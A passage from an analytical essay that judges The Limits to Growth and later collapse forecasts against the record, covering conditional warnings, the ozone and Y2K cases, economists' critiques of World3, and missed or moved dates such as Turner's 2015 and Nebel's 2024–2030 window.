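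The correction also does not remove Hansen's error about how fast forcing would grow. In the scenario he described as most plausible, forcing grew 27 per cent faster than it actually did, so the projected temperature for 2017 was too high. He was about right on how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas would cause.

*The Limits to Growth* is harder to correct in this way. Emissions are an input to a climate model, so anyone can replace the assumed figures with the real ones without changing the physics. The World3 model calculates population, industry, food and pollution from one another. Replacing its population figures with the real ones would overwrite part of what the model is supposed to explain.

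The only things left to adjust are the starting stocks and the strengths of the relationships, which Nebel and colleagues adjusted when they refitted the model in 2023. But adjusting a relationship until the model matches the data is different from supplying separately measured emissions, because the more of the model a researcher fits to the record, the less a good match with that record proves. A fairer test would adjust only quantities that can be measured independently, such as the number of children families have at a given income, and then check whether the rest of the model matches the data.

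Simple rescaling would not work either, because World3 has many delays and thresholds, and its distinctive result is a turn from growth to decline. Halving the growth of industry may delay the collapse, change its cause or prevent it altogether, and only a new run of the model can show which.

### Warnings that people heed

In Hansen's case the condition failed for many reasons, most of them unconnected with his testimony. But sometimes a condition fails because of the warning. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1936 that a public prediction about society can become one of the causes of what happens next. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the message, workers organised, and their organisations slowed or stopped the process Marx had described.

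The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that it would be deeply unjust to mock people who prophesy disaster in such cases because things had not turned out so badly. He reasoned that they make their prophecies in order to prevent the disaster, and that their warnings may be the reason it did not happen.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy found a further difficulty, which is that people rarely act on a disaster they regard as merely possible. If they do act and the disaster never comes, it starts to seem that it was never going to, and they take the next warning less seriously. His answer, which he published in 2002 and called enlightened catastrophism, was to treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future in order to find the will to avert it. This may motivate people, but it turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional prediction, which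 is bound to be false if it succeeds in averting the disaster. Meadows and colleagues kept their warning conditional, which makes it less dramatic but much easier to judge fairly.

Jonas was right that a heeded warning is not a mistake, but anyone whose predicted disaster hasn't happened can make the same defence. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show the problem. In the first, someone says, "If you go in you will get hurt." The listener stays outside, and moments later the roof falls in. In the second, from the philosopher David Lewis, a mushroom expert looks at some wholesome mushrooms and says, "You won't eat those and live." The listener leaves them alone. Neither listener is harmed, but only the first warning was right, and we need separate evidence about the roof and the mushrooms to know that.

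Someone who says that a warning worked therefore has to show that the harm would have followed if people had carried on as before, that they changed course, that the change was large enough to prevent the harm, and that the warning caused the change.

The ozone layer is the clearest case in which all four hold. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Laboratory measurements, observations of the atmosphere and modelling have since firmly established the connection, according to *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009). Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, so there is little doubt that the warning caused the change.

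To find out whether the change had made the difference, Newman and colleagues simulated the atmosphere twice. In the first case, which NASA calls the "world avoided", governments never regulate CFCs and production grows by about 3 per cent a year. The second case is the future expected under the treaty. In the world avoided, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing within five years. Scientists had already observed the chemical process responsible in the ozone hole over Antarctica. By 2060 the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Late in the simulation, nearly two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone, and people in a city like Washington would burn after five minutes in the sun.

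Nobody can observe the world avoided, so this result comes only from a model. The science blog All-geo, in *It's official*, points out that the simulation omits the effect of CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, on sea surface temperature, and does not properly represent how extra ultraviolet light would change the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. The simulation also assumes that without a treaty people would have kept increasing their use of CFCs for another half-century, although manufacturers might have found cheaper substitutes. These doubts affect the dates and scale of the damage, but they hardly weaken the conclusion that continued use would have caused serious harm, because the evidence for the chemistry does not depend on the simulation.

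The year-2000 computer problem is more disputed. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent years and a lot of money on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries relied less on old software and benefited from corrections that suppliers had made elsewhere.

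Two of the four things are easy to establish here. People changed course, and they did so because of the warnings. Some unrepaired programs would certainly have failed, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it happen. But the alarming forecasts were about failures spreading between systems until power, banking and transport broke down. Nobody could test that by setting one clock forward, and nobody has built a "world avoided" for computers as thorough as the one for ozone. The experience of the less prepared countries is some evidence against the worst forecasts, though it is weaker than it looks if those countries were using software that others had repaired. It is fair to say that the repairs prevented many faults, but much less certain that they prevented a catastrophe.

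A similar claim for *The Limits to Growth* would be that the book helped to prevent the collapse it described, most plausibly by persuading people to have smaller families. Fertility has fallen by enough to matter, but it has fallen almost everywhere, under very different governments, and it is still falling fast half a century after the book came out. A defender of the claim would need to trace some of the decline to the book, for example through family-planning programmes that governments began because of it. She would also need to show that the collapse would otherwise have come. Her only evidence for that is World3, whose relationships lack the kind of independent support that chemists gave to the link between CFCs and ozone.

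## Judging the assumptions without waiting for the outcome

The only evidence that unchanged growth would have ended in collapse comes from the World3 model, so the case for the warning depends on whether the model's assumptions are credible. Critics could start checking those assumptions in 1972, when *The Limits to Growth* was published. An argument about the future fails if its conclusion does not follow from its premises or if there is good reason to reject a premise, and readers can find either fault as soon as the argument is published.

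Critics can judge a warning's assumptions before the outcome is known, but they need to see those assumptions first. *The Limits to Growth* only summarised its model. Hecox (1976) writes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the full technical report took more than two and a half years to come out, and that only a few groups of critics saw drafts before then.

In outline, the argument is:

1. Population and industrial capital grow exponentially unless something stops them.
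2. The earth has a limited amount of ore and farmland, and a limited capacity to absorb pollution.
3. Technology can raise these limits, but only in steps, and growth then reaches the next limit.
4. Because of delays, people and nature respond to a limit only after growth has passed it.
5. Therefore population and capital will overshoot their limits and collapse.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because population could overshoot slightly and settle back. A collapse requires the overshoot to do lasting damage, and Meadows and colleagues add that overshoot generally reduces what the environment can support. They also acknowledge an "unspoken assumption" behind their technology runs that people let growth continue until some natural limit stops it. With these additions the conclusion follows, so most critics attacked the premises.

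### Exponential growth

In *Silly, yet important book*, a review for the journal *Demography*, McGinnis (1973) complained that the book's conclusion was built in from the start, because exponential assumptions produce exponential results. He cited the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who had fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off, to American census figures from 1800 to 1910. The two curves fitted the past about equally well but gave drastically different forecasts. McGinnis argued that when the data don't settle the choice, a modeller should consider how people behave. If people can recognise a limit and have fewer children, the logistic curve is the better choice.

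McGinnis had not seen the equations, and he wrongly assumed that the team had made population an exponential function of time. In World3, growth comes from births and investment, which respond to food, pollution and income. But he was right that nobody can tell from decades of rising figures whether people will choose to slow growth.

In *World dynamics* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus made a more specific objection to World2, the simpler model that Jay Forrester had built before World3. He explained his objection in an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, but almost every study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus ran a simplified version of the model with a steady or slightly falling population, people became richer than ever before.

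Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had isolated one equation from the model and held everything else constant. When they ran the whole model, birth rates fell as incomes rose, much as they do in the real world. Ugo Bardi, who defends the book, recounts this exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). The reply shows that World2 as a whole did not contradict the data, but not that the disputed equation was right, because other equations could have produced the same fall. Nordhaus's objection matters less for World3, where people want fewer children as industrial output per head rises.

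### Fixed limits

Julian Simon, an economist and one of the book's best-known opponents, denied that resources are fixed in any useful sense, because what counts as a resource changes. People had worried about shortages of timber for ships since the 1500s, but shipbuilders eventually switched to iron and then steel. In *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon argued that copper would never run out. As it became scarcer, its price would rise, so people would look for more, recycle it, use less and eventually find a better substitute.

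Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972), the three economists who reviewed the book in the *New York Times*, had already objected that World3 has no prices. In the real world, they wrote, rising prices encourage people to save scarce materials, explore for more and switch to cheaper ones, such as plastics instead of metal. They added that resource prices had stayed low, which gave little sign of coming shortages. They also forecast that people would be tapping nuclear fusion for almost unlimited energy within 50 years, but in 2022 no fusion plant was supplying electricity.

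World3 does include one response to scarcity. Mining takes up a growing share of capital, which has some of the effect of a rising price. In the model this only makes industry poorer, whereas in Simon's account the higher cost also leads someone to find a substitute for copper.

Prices work best for things someone owns. Nordhaus told Oltmans that he worried less about coal, ores and oil, whose prices rise as they become scarce, than about clean air and water, which the price system cannot be expected to protect. Simon's argument is therefore much stronger against the standard run, in which resources run short, than against BAU2, in which pollution causes the collapse.

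*Models of Doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973), by a research group at the University of Sussex, examined the pollution equations behind *The Limits to Growth*. Hecox reports that the group objected to treating all pollutants as one, partly because this hides the local problems that are likely to provoke people into acting. The objection is a good one for smoke and sewage, but weaker for carbon dioxide, which is invisible and spreads around the world. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, two critics from the research institute Resources for the Future, told the US Congress in 1973 that carbon dioxide might impose "relatively firm long-term limits".

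### Technology in steps

Kneese and Ridker objected mainly to how the model treated technology. "The authors load their case by letting some things grow exponentially and others not," they testified. In the model, population, capital and pollution compound every year, while technology improves in single steps or not at all. Passell, Roberts and Ross noted that the model allowed technology, at most, to double resources, double crop yields and cut pollution from each source by three-quarters. They were wrong to say that every run of the model collapses, but the objection about technology does not depend on that claim.

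A simple calculation, separate from World3, shows how much the difference matters. If a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r*, it will last ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. The table applies this formula to the book's 250-year stock, assuming that output grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Technology | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 71 years |
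| One step that doubles the usable stock | 92 years |
| Resource use per unit of output falls by 2 per cent a year | 125 years |
| Resource use per unit of output falls by 3 per cent a year | 250 years |
| Resource use per unit of output falls by 3.5 per cent a year | For ever |

Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by only 21 years, but steady improvement in efficiency can delay it by centuries. In the last row, total use shrinks by half a per cent a year, so all future use adds up to less than the stock. Nobody knows whether efficiency could improve that fast for so long, but assuming that it cannot improve steadily at all decides the question in advance.

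Meadows and colleagues mainly replied that growth still ended in collapse in all their technology runs. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, answered that these runs change only the size of the limits, and that they leave out continuing technical progress and don't let producers replace scarce inputs with plentiful ones. If every run shares the assumption that critics dispute, additional runs that end in collapse don't add evidence for that assumption.

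Nordhaus then built a much smaller model to find out how much progress would be enough. Output depends on labour, capital, land, natural resources and the level of technology. Land is fixed, capital keeps pace with output, and people use up a constant percentage of the remaining resources each year. Without technical progress, income per head falls, because more people share the same land and resources dwindle. It rises if

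*h* > (1 − *ω* − *δ*)*n* + *λμ*

where *h* is the yearly rate of technical progress, *n* is population growth and *μ* is the percentage of remaining resources used each year. The other symbols measure how strongly output responds to labour (*ω* = 0.6), capital (*δ* = 0.2) and resources (*λ* = 0.1). If population grows by 1 per cent a year and people use 0.5 per cent of the remaining resources, technology has to improve by only 0.25 per cent a year. In developed countries it had historically improved by 1 to 2 per cent.

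This apparent reversal also depends on an assumption about substitution. Nordhaus's equation lets labour and capital replace resources without limit, so output can keep growing while resource use shrinks almost to nothing. He calls an input "essential" if, at a given level of technology, every unit of output needs some minimum amount of it. If resources are essential, output eventually grows only at the rate of technical progress minus the rate at which resource use declines. With the same figures, technology then has to improve by more than 1.5 per cent a year to raise income per head. That is six times the earlier figure and in the middle of the historical range, so past progress is reassuring only if substitution is easy.

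Meadows and colleagues also replied, in *A Response to Sussex*, that the Sussex group had applied "micro reasoning to macro problems", had offered no model of its own, and had not described precisely what technology and social change would allow growth to continue. But a critic can show that a model's assumptions are wrong without building another model or explaining how growth could continue. The reply is stronger against critics who also claimed that growth was safe, because they did need to explain how it could continue.

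The history of whaling gave Meadows and colleagues some support. Whalers responded to each shortage with more power and better technology, and wiped out one species after another. Such technology helps people take more from a limited stock, while the improvements in the table reduce how much they need. Whether technology delays or hastens a collapse therefore depends partly on which kind people develop.

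### Late responses

Some of the delays in World3, such as the years children take to grow up, are beyond dispute. But Meadows and colleagues also claimed that political and social institutions almost never change until a need has arisen. Nordhaus told Oltmans that this kind of modelling treats people as "dumb lemmings" who go over the cliff without a thought. Forrester's model included neither prices nor politics, so the people in it could not notice a problem and act.

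Passell, Roberts and Ross pointed out that in one of Forrester's earlier scenarios, crowding brought population growth to zero before pollution and shortages took over. They accused the *Limits* team of changing the assumptions to remove this possibility, partly by having crowding raise birth rates.

The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample to the claim that institutions almost never act early. In 1987, 13 years after the first scientific warning and decades before most of the projected damage, governments agreed to cut CFCs by half, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. But one treaty, about chemicals that industry could replace, does not show that governments would act as quickly to limit growth. Hecox fairly objected that the critics relied on people's ability to adapt without explaining why they could ignore the time that societies take to recognise a problem.

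### Changing the numbers

If a result disappears when a modeller slightly changes an uncertain number, the result is only as reliable as that number. Meadows and colleagues argued that their model's overall pattern of behaviour would survive such changes because it came from the model's structure. Several critics tested that claim.

The blogger eoinaldo reports in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* that Sam Cole and Robert Curnow of the Sussex group found the results highly sensitive to the numbers chosen. When they started the model in 1850 instead of 1900, it collapsed in 1970. This suggests that the date of the collapse depends heavily on where the run begins, though it is perhaps unfair to expect equations written for the twentieth century to describe 1850. McGinnis cites another test, from 1972, in which Robert Boyd changed some of the equations in World2 and the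 model produced a utopia instead of a collapse.

Nordhaus also showed that a model's behaviour mode can change even when its structure does not. He wrote a few equations in which workers produce food with diminishing returns and have more children when they are better off. Output per head oscillated regularly when the two production coefficients were both 3.5, but fluctuated with no regular pattern when he raised them to 4.0 and 4.1. The team therefore could not assume that World3 was less sensitive to such changes, though this example does not prove that it was as sensitive.

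Wikipedia attributes to Donella Meadows herself a list of the structural assumptions in World3 that she considered most dubious and also sensitive enough to cause concern. One is that a given amount of capital always yields the same output, however much capital there already is. Another is that labour generally has little effect on output. Both are central to how industry grows in the model, and her doubts are hard to dismiss as hostility from economists.

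Strong data could have settled some of these arguments, but the data were limited. Nordhaus wrote in 1973 that in World2 "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". In Resilience, Bardi calls this unfair because Forrester had calibrated his model on historical figures, and adds that Newton did not derive the law of gravitation by fitting a curve either. But astronomers could test Newton's law on many planets and moons, while the world modellers had one world and 70 years of history, which they had already used to adjust their equations.

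Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reports that Dennis Meadows defended the pollution equations by saying that the model matched actual trends from 1900 to 1970. As McGinnis pointed out, this match was to be expected, because the team had fitted its curves to those same years.

### Unsupported or false

A critic who discredits a premise of *The Limits to Growth* shows that the projected collapse is unsupported, but the collapse could still happen, either for another reason or because the premise turns out to be true after all. Similarly, a fortune-teller who sees appendicitis in a customer's palm has no good grounds for her diagnosis, but the customer may still have appendicitis.

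Nordhaus conceded in 1992 that critics "would have gone too far" if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen. If an essential resource runs out and technology fails to make up for it, even perfectly functioning prices cannot prevent a decline, because they can signal scarcity but cannot create more of the resource. He concluded that only evidence about substitution, population and technical progress could settle the debate.

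The objections damage some of the book's claims more than others. If even one premise is doubtful, the book can't justify saying that growth "will certainly stop" within a century. But a warning that growth might end in collapse needs only a reasonable chance that the premises are true, and none of the critics ruled that out. Someone who expected a collapse only because of World3 should return to whatever they would have thought without the model, rather than conclude that a collapse is unlikely.

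A close match between later data and the standard run does not make a bad premise sound either. A successful forecast supports a premise only if the forecast would probably have failed without that premise. In the standard run, the assumption about extraction costs that later causes the collapse hardly affects the curves until about half of the resources are gone, so a model with a more optimistic assumption could match the same data.

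The book's carbon dioxide graph shows why the reasons behind a forecast matter. It projected a concentration in the air of about 380 parts per million in 2000. McGinnis objected that the team had extended the curve from only 13 annual measurements, and his own fit to the same measurements gave 344. The recorded figure was 370, according to eoinaldo, so the book came much closer. But the 13 measurements alone could not show which curve was right, because McGinnis's fitted them well too. Meadows and colleagues had also assumed that people would keep burning fossil fuels unabated. That was a better reason to expect a steep rise, and critics could have judged it in 1972.

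## Claims whose dates have passed, and dates that were moved

The carbon dioxide figure for 2000 was one of several claims in the 1972 book that came with a date. Such claims are easier to score than a whole book because one can record what the author assumed, when the outcome was due and what happened. The table lists these details for five claims that Meadows and colleagues made, or that readers believe they made. "Untested" again means that the condition was not met.

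| Claim | Condition | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world will have around 7 billion people | No sharp rise in death rates | 2000 | Death rates fell; population was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion | Too high |
| Population growth will not level off | No sharp rise in death rates | Until 2000 | Population kept growing | Right |
| Known oil reserves will run out | Use grows by 3.9 per cent a year and nobody finds more | 1990 | Use grew more slowly and companies found more | Untested |
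| Five times the known oil reserves will run out | Use grows by 3.9 per cent a year | 2020 | Use grew about half as fast | Untested |
| Most important minerals will be extremely costly | Demand keeps growing exponentially | About 2070 | | Open |

### Seven billion people

Meadows and colleagues wrote that the world could expect around 7 billion people in 30 more years, unless death rates rose sharply. They later mention "the 7 billion people expected by the year 2000". United Nations estimates put the population in 2000 at 6.1 to 6.2 billion, depending on the revision.

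This forecast missed, because its stated condition held and the figure was about 14 per cent too high. The error in growth was larger. The team started from 3.6 billion people in 1970 and expected another 3.4 billion, but the actual increase was only about 2.5 billion, so they overestimated it by about a third. The forecast has no explicit condition about fertility, whereas the next sentence in the book, which forecasts a fourfold increase over 60 years, does. That weakens the defence someone might offer that the team was taking high fertility for granted.

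To reach 7 billion by 2000, population had to grow by 2.2 per cent a year, slightly faster than in 1970. That was a natural guess because the growth rate had risen for three centuries, but it had already peaked. The world passed 7 billion in about 2011. The main warning doesn't depend on the population in 2000, so the error weakens it only a little. Still, the team overestimated growth, and a faster-growing population would reach any limit sooner.

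The claim that population would not level off before 2000 was safer, and it was right.

### The table of mineral reserves

The best-known failed forecast in *The Limits to Growth* is that minerals would run out by 2000. It comes from a table in the second chapter that gives three estimates of how long each of 19 fuels and metals would last.

Known oil reserves in 1970 were 455 billion barrels, enough to last 31 years at that year's rate of use. But use was growing by 3.9 per cent a year, so Meadows and colleagues also calculated how long the oil would last if that growth continued. The formula is ln(1 + *rs*)/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate and *s* is the lifetime at constant use. With *r* at 0.039 and *s* at 31 years, it gives 20 years. They then assumed five times the known reserves, which raises *s* to 155 years and the result to 50 years. Five times the oil lasts only two and a half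 times as long because annual use grows sevenfold over those 50 years.

If the years are counted from 1970, oil would run out in 2001, 1990 or 2020, depending on the assumptions. The number of resources that would run out by 2000 varies just as widely.

| Assumptions | Resources that run out by 2000, of 19 |
|---|---|
| Constant use, known reserves | 6 |
| Growing use, known reserves | 10 |
| Growing use, five times the known reserves | 1 (gold) |

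Each of these figures is a pure projection. It becomes a forecast of exhaustion only if the reader also believes that use will follow the assumed path and that companies will find no more than the assumed amount.

According to Turner, the three economists who reviewed the book in the *New York Times* in 1972 claimed that it predicted the depletion of many resources by about 1990. In 2012, Ronald Bailey, who had written the "Dr. Doom" article in *Forbes*, listed the constant-use lifetimes of nine resources in Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*. He concluded that most of them would be "entirely used up before the end of the 20th century". By his figures, lead, mercury, silver, tin and zinc would have run out by then, but oil, copper, natural gas and tungsten would have lasted into the next century.

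Bailey also explains why such figures are a poor guide to when a mineral will run out. Reserves are deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, and few companies will pay to look for copper that the world won't need for another 40 years. The reserves of many minerals therefore always seem to be a few decades from running out.

Meadows and colleagues knew that the table was crude. They wrote that real availability depends on much more complicated factors, using chromium as an example. Known reserves would last 420 years at constant use and 95 years at growing use. A separate model gave about 125 years. It allowed for rising costs, better mining and substitution, which is close to what critics said World3 lacked. In that run, chromium becomes more expensive, people use it more sparingly, and other materials have replaced it in 60 per cent of its original uses by the time mining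 stops.

But the critics who came away with the year 2000 in mind were not entirely to blame for the misreading. *The Limits to Growth* described the growing-use figure as the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth in use continued, and said that at the present rate of growth copper "would actually last only 21 years". It also opened the discussion with a quotation warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century, even at higher prices.

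By 2012, on Bailey's figures, the world had produced nearly 1 trillion barrels of oil since 1972 and still had known reserves of about 1.2 trillion. Together that is 4.8 times the reserves in the table, very close to the five times supposed. The assumed growth rate was wrong. At 3.9 per cent a year, use would have risen about fivefold by 2012, but it only doubled, partly because oil became much more expensive in the 1970s. Discovery mattered more for copper. Miners had dug up about 400 million tonnes since 1970, well over the 280 million tonnes of reserves known at the start, and known reserves had still grown to 690 million. Mercury lasted because people wanted less of it.

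The conditions attached to the table's dates were not met, so the dates are not failed predictions. The table's arithmetic is easier to defend than the alarm it raised, because growth in oil use soon slowed. The Limits to Growth gives its actual resource forecast a few pages later. It says that the great majority of important resources will be extremely costly in 100 years, whatever people discover, recycle or replace, as long as demand keeps growing exponentially. Anyone can check that forecast against prices in about 2070.

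Bailey also checks several other figures that depend on trends continuing. He reports that the team extended the growth of ten national economies to 2000 but insisted that the results were not predictions. In 2010 dollars, this gave an income per head of $120,000 in Japan and $500 in China. The actual figures were $46,000 and $1,200. The team also calculated that farmers would need 3 billion hectares by 2000 if yields did not improve. Yields improved, and cropland grew only from 1.4 to 1.5 billion hectares.

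Bailey derived the fertiliser forecast himself. Meadows and colleagues reported that use had been doubling about every ten years, and he inferred that it should have reached 400 million tonnes by 2012, when the actual figure was 150 million. (Doubling every ten years from 50 million in 1970 would actually give 800 million by 2010.) These gaps show that growth rates changed, not that the team's arithmetic was wrong. A critic who cites them is therefore also showing that the book's condition failed, at least if "unchanged" means the same growth rates.

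### Turner's date and Quiggin's test

Some of the book's supporters have set bolder dates than its authors did. Turner wrote in 2014 that the collapse in the standard run begins in about 2015, when industrial output per head starts to fall sharply. He thought the world was following this run closely, so he concluded that the world appeared to be "on the cusp of collapse".

He hedged this in places, noting that The Limits to Growth had warned against reading its time scale too precisely, and writing that the early stages of collapse could occur within a decade or might already be under way. He thought that growth in industrial output was slowing in a way that fitted a peak, but his figures stopped in 2007, before most of the financial crisis that he suspected might be the first sign of collapse.

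John Quiggin, an Australian economist, didn't believe Turner's claim and asked on his blog whether anyone would back it by predicting that world industrial output per head would fall by 5 per cent or more around 2015 and then keep declining sharply. If the downturn came, he said, he would admit in 2016 that he had been wrong. This is a good test because it specifies a quantity, a date and the size of the fall, and requires the fall to last.

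The predicted date became vague in the comments under Quiggin's post, where one reader remembered Turner as saying that the decline would begin somewhere between 2015 and 2030. In Turner's account, the rising cost of extracting oil helps to cause the collapse, so Quiggin expected a collapse to come with a surge in the oil price. In 2015 the price was plunging. Another reader took this, too, as a sign of scarcity, arguing that buyers could no longer afford to pay more. Oil prices cannot test the theory if both high and low prices count as confirming it.

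Industrial output did not fall. A good measure of it is manufacturing value added, the value of what factories produce minus the cost of their materials and other inputs. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2025* (2025), this rose 17.3 per cent after inflation, from $1,649 per head in 2015 to $1,934 in 2024. SDG Action's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure* puts the rise from 2015 to 2025 at 18.1 per cent. Manufacturing is only part of industry, and value added does not measure physical output, but these figures would hardly have risen so much if industrial output had fallen sharply and stayed low. Turner's date was wrong, and the decade he allowed for the early stages has also passed.

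Quiggin's requirement that the fall should last mattered during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the second quarter of 2020, world manufacturing output was 11.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to *World Manufacturing Production* (2021), a report by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). A year later output had risen by 18.2 per cent, to almost 5 per cent above its level in the same quarter of 2019. Someone who looked only at the size of the 2020 fall could have concluded that the fall Turner predicted had come five years late.

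The world average hides large differences between regions. The UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure* reports that manufacturing value added per head has risen by 47.9 per cent since 2015 in Central and Southern Asia but fallen by 16.7 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. World3 treats the world as a single region, so a fair test has to use the average, though a reader in Latin America might still have found Turner's date convincing.

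The failed prediction is mainly Turner's, since Meadows and colleagues gave no date for the downturn. But he took his date from their standard run, so the failure is also evidence against that run's timing, and against the idea that the run is accurate enough to predict when a collapse will begin.

### The window from 2024 to 2030

Nebel, Kling and colleagues gave a later date in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). After refitting World3 to recent data, they described an interconnected collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion. They also noted with concern that the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, had been falling since 2019. Its education component began to fall in 2021, and the world death rate had risen in 2020 for the first time since 1964.

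These changes coincided with the pandemic, and the main ones have since reversed. The United Nations Development Programme, which publishes the index, reports that it was above its pre-pandemic level by 2023. The United Nations' 2024 population estimates show that life expectancy had recovered in nearly all countries. Nebel and colleagues noted that the pandemic had affected the data and that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events.

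The rise in deaths in 2020 is weak evidence for the standard run, although it seems to match Turner's account, in which the death rate climbs from about that year. In the standard run, the extra deaths follow from industrial decline. A virus caused the extra deaths in 2020, and World3 does not model epidemics.

Industrial output is a better sign to watch than population, because it turns down first in the standard run. In the refitted model, it peaks at about the time Nebel and colleagues were writing. They acknowledged that in the actual figures, growth had slowed but output had not yet turned down.

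Manufacturing still shows no turning point. The UN Statistics Division reports that it grew by 1.6 per cent in 2023 and estimates growth of 2.7 per cent for 2024. The United Nations' *International Yearbook of Industrial Statistics 2025* (2025) gives 2.9 per cent for 2024. Manufacturing value added per head reached a record in 2025, according to the summary of an expert meeting (United Nations, 2026).

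Global industrial production was still growing in 2026. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, a data brief for the International Monetary Fund, estimate from a sample of 118 economies that it rose by 0.5 per cent in the first quarter. World population grows by about 0.2 per cent a quarter, so output per head also rose. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), which surveys purchasing managers, reported another solid rise in factory production in July, but greater risks for the months ahead.

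The peak is therefore already about three years later than in the refitted model. That is a small error for a model that covers two centuries, and the forecast of a collapse by 2030 still has four years left. Nebel and colleagues were honest in warning that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon", but the warning makes the 2030 date hard to use as a test. For the date to be a test, they would have to say how late the collapse could be before they concluded that the model was wrong.

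### Corrections and evasions

Moving a predicted date can be good science. Edmond Halley predicted that the comet now named after him would return around the end of 1758. Before anyone had seen it return, the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and that it would be closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. Its closest approach came on 13 March, just about within his margin.

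The American preacher William Miller expected the second coming of Christ by March 1844. When nothing happened, his followers recalculated and settled on 22 October. They admitted that the first date had failed, and their second was more exact than Clairaut's. But they had only reread the same scriptures and had learned nothing new about the world.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell such cases apart. He observed that scientists rarely give up a theory after one failed prediction. They work within a research programme, which has a hard core of ideas they protect and a surrounding belt of assumptions they are willing to change. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. Clairaut left Newton's laws alone, changed his assumptions about the comet's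 path, and made a new prediction that came true.

The hard core of *The Limits to Growth* is the idea that growth, limits and delays together produce overshoot and collapse. The belt includes the size of the resource stock and the strength of the links in the model, and the dates depend on these assumptions. Researchers should be free to change the assumptions, but to be fair, anyone who moves a date must cite new evidence, count the missed date as a miss and give a new date that could also be missed. The table applies this rule to six later versions of the warning.

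| Version | New evidence or method | Earlier miss | New claim at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Limits*, 1992 | Twenty more years of data | None yet | The world has already passed some limits |
| *The 30-Year Update*, 2004 | More data and new measures of welfare and environmental damage | None yet | Population peaks about 2030 in the standard run |
| Randers, *2052*, 2012 | More weight on climate change | None yet | Population peaks at about 8.1 billion in the early 2040s |
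| Turner's cheap-extraction run, 2014 | New ways of extracting oil and gas | None yet | Output drops rapidly at about 2030 |
| Earth4All, 2022 | A new model with regions and inequality | Not counted | Population peaks at about 8.8 billion around 2050 |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | Fifty years of data | Not counted | Collapse between 2024 and 2030 |

When the 1992 and 2004 editions came out, none of the turning points in the standard run had passed, so there was no missed downturn to explain. The 1992 edition argued that the world had already gone beyond some of its limits. This made the warning more urgent but not much easier to test, because a society can live beyond its limits for a long time before anything visibly declines. The 2004 edition made the model easier to test. As Nebel and colleagues explain, it added a welfare index and the ecological footprint, a measure of how much productive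 land people's consumption requires. Researchers can compare both directly with published figures.

Turner's paper also gave a second, later date. He reran the model on the assumption that new methods, such as hydraulic fracturing, would keep oil and gas cheap to extract for longer. In that run, growth pauses briefly at about 2015 and resumes, and the collapse comes one to two decades later but is faster. Turner published this run before his first date had failed, and he tied it to a development that others can check. A supporter may fairly fall back on the later date if she has evidence that extraction stayed cheap. The fact that no collapse occurred in 2015 can't be that evidence, because it is the failure she is trying to explain.

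Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, took a bigger risk in his book *2052*, which he presented as a forecast rather than a scenario. Turner summarises it as placing the collapse after 2050, largely because of climate change. Randers also forecast that world population would peak at about 8.1 billion in the early 2040s, a claim specific enough to fail within 15 years. On United Nations figures, population passed that level in about 2024 and is still growing, so he was wrong about the size of the peak.

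Earth4All, a project that the Club of Rome launched with three research institutions, changed the predicted outcome as well as the date. Randers co-wrote its 2022 book. In its scenario for present policies, called Too Little Too Late, social tension rises and wellbeing declines. Nebel and colleagues observe that the project no longer focuses on sharp falls in the main variables. The new model may well be more realistic, but a gradual loss of wellbeing is not the decline in population and industrial capacity that the 1972 book warned of. If it happens, supporters should not count it as a success for the original warning.

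Earth4All's population forecast is easier to check. In 2023 the project forecast that world population would peak at about 8.8 billion, well below the peak forecast by the United Nations. At the current pace, the population will pass 8.8 billion in 2033 or 2034.

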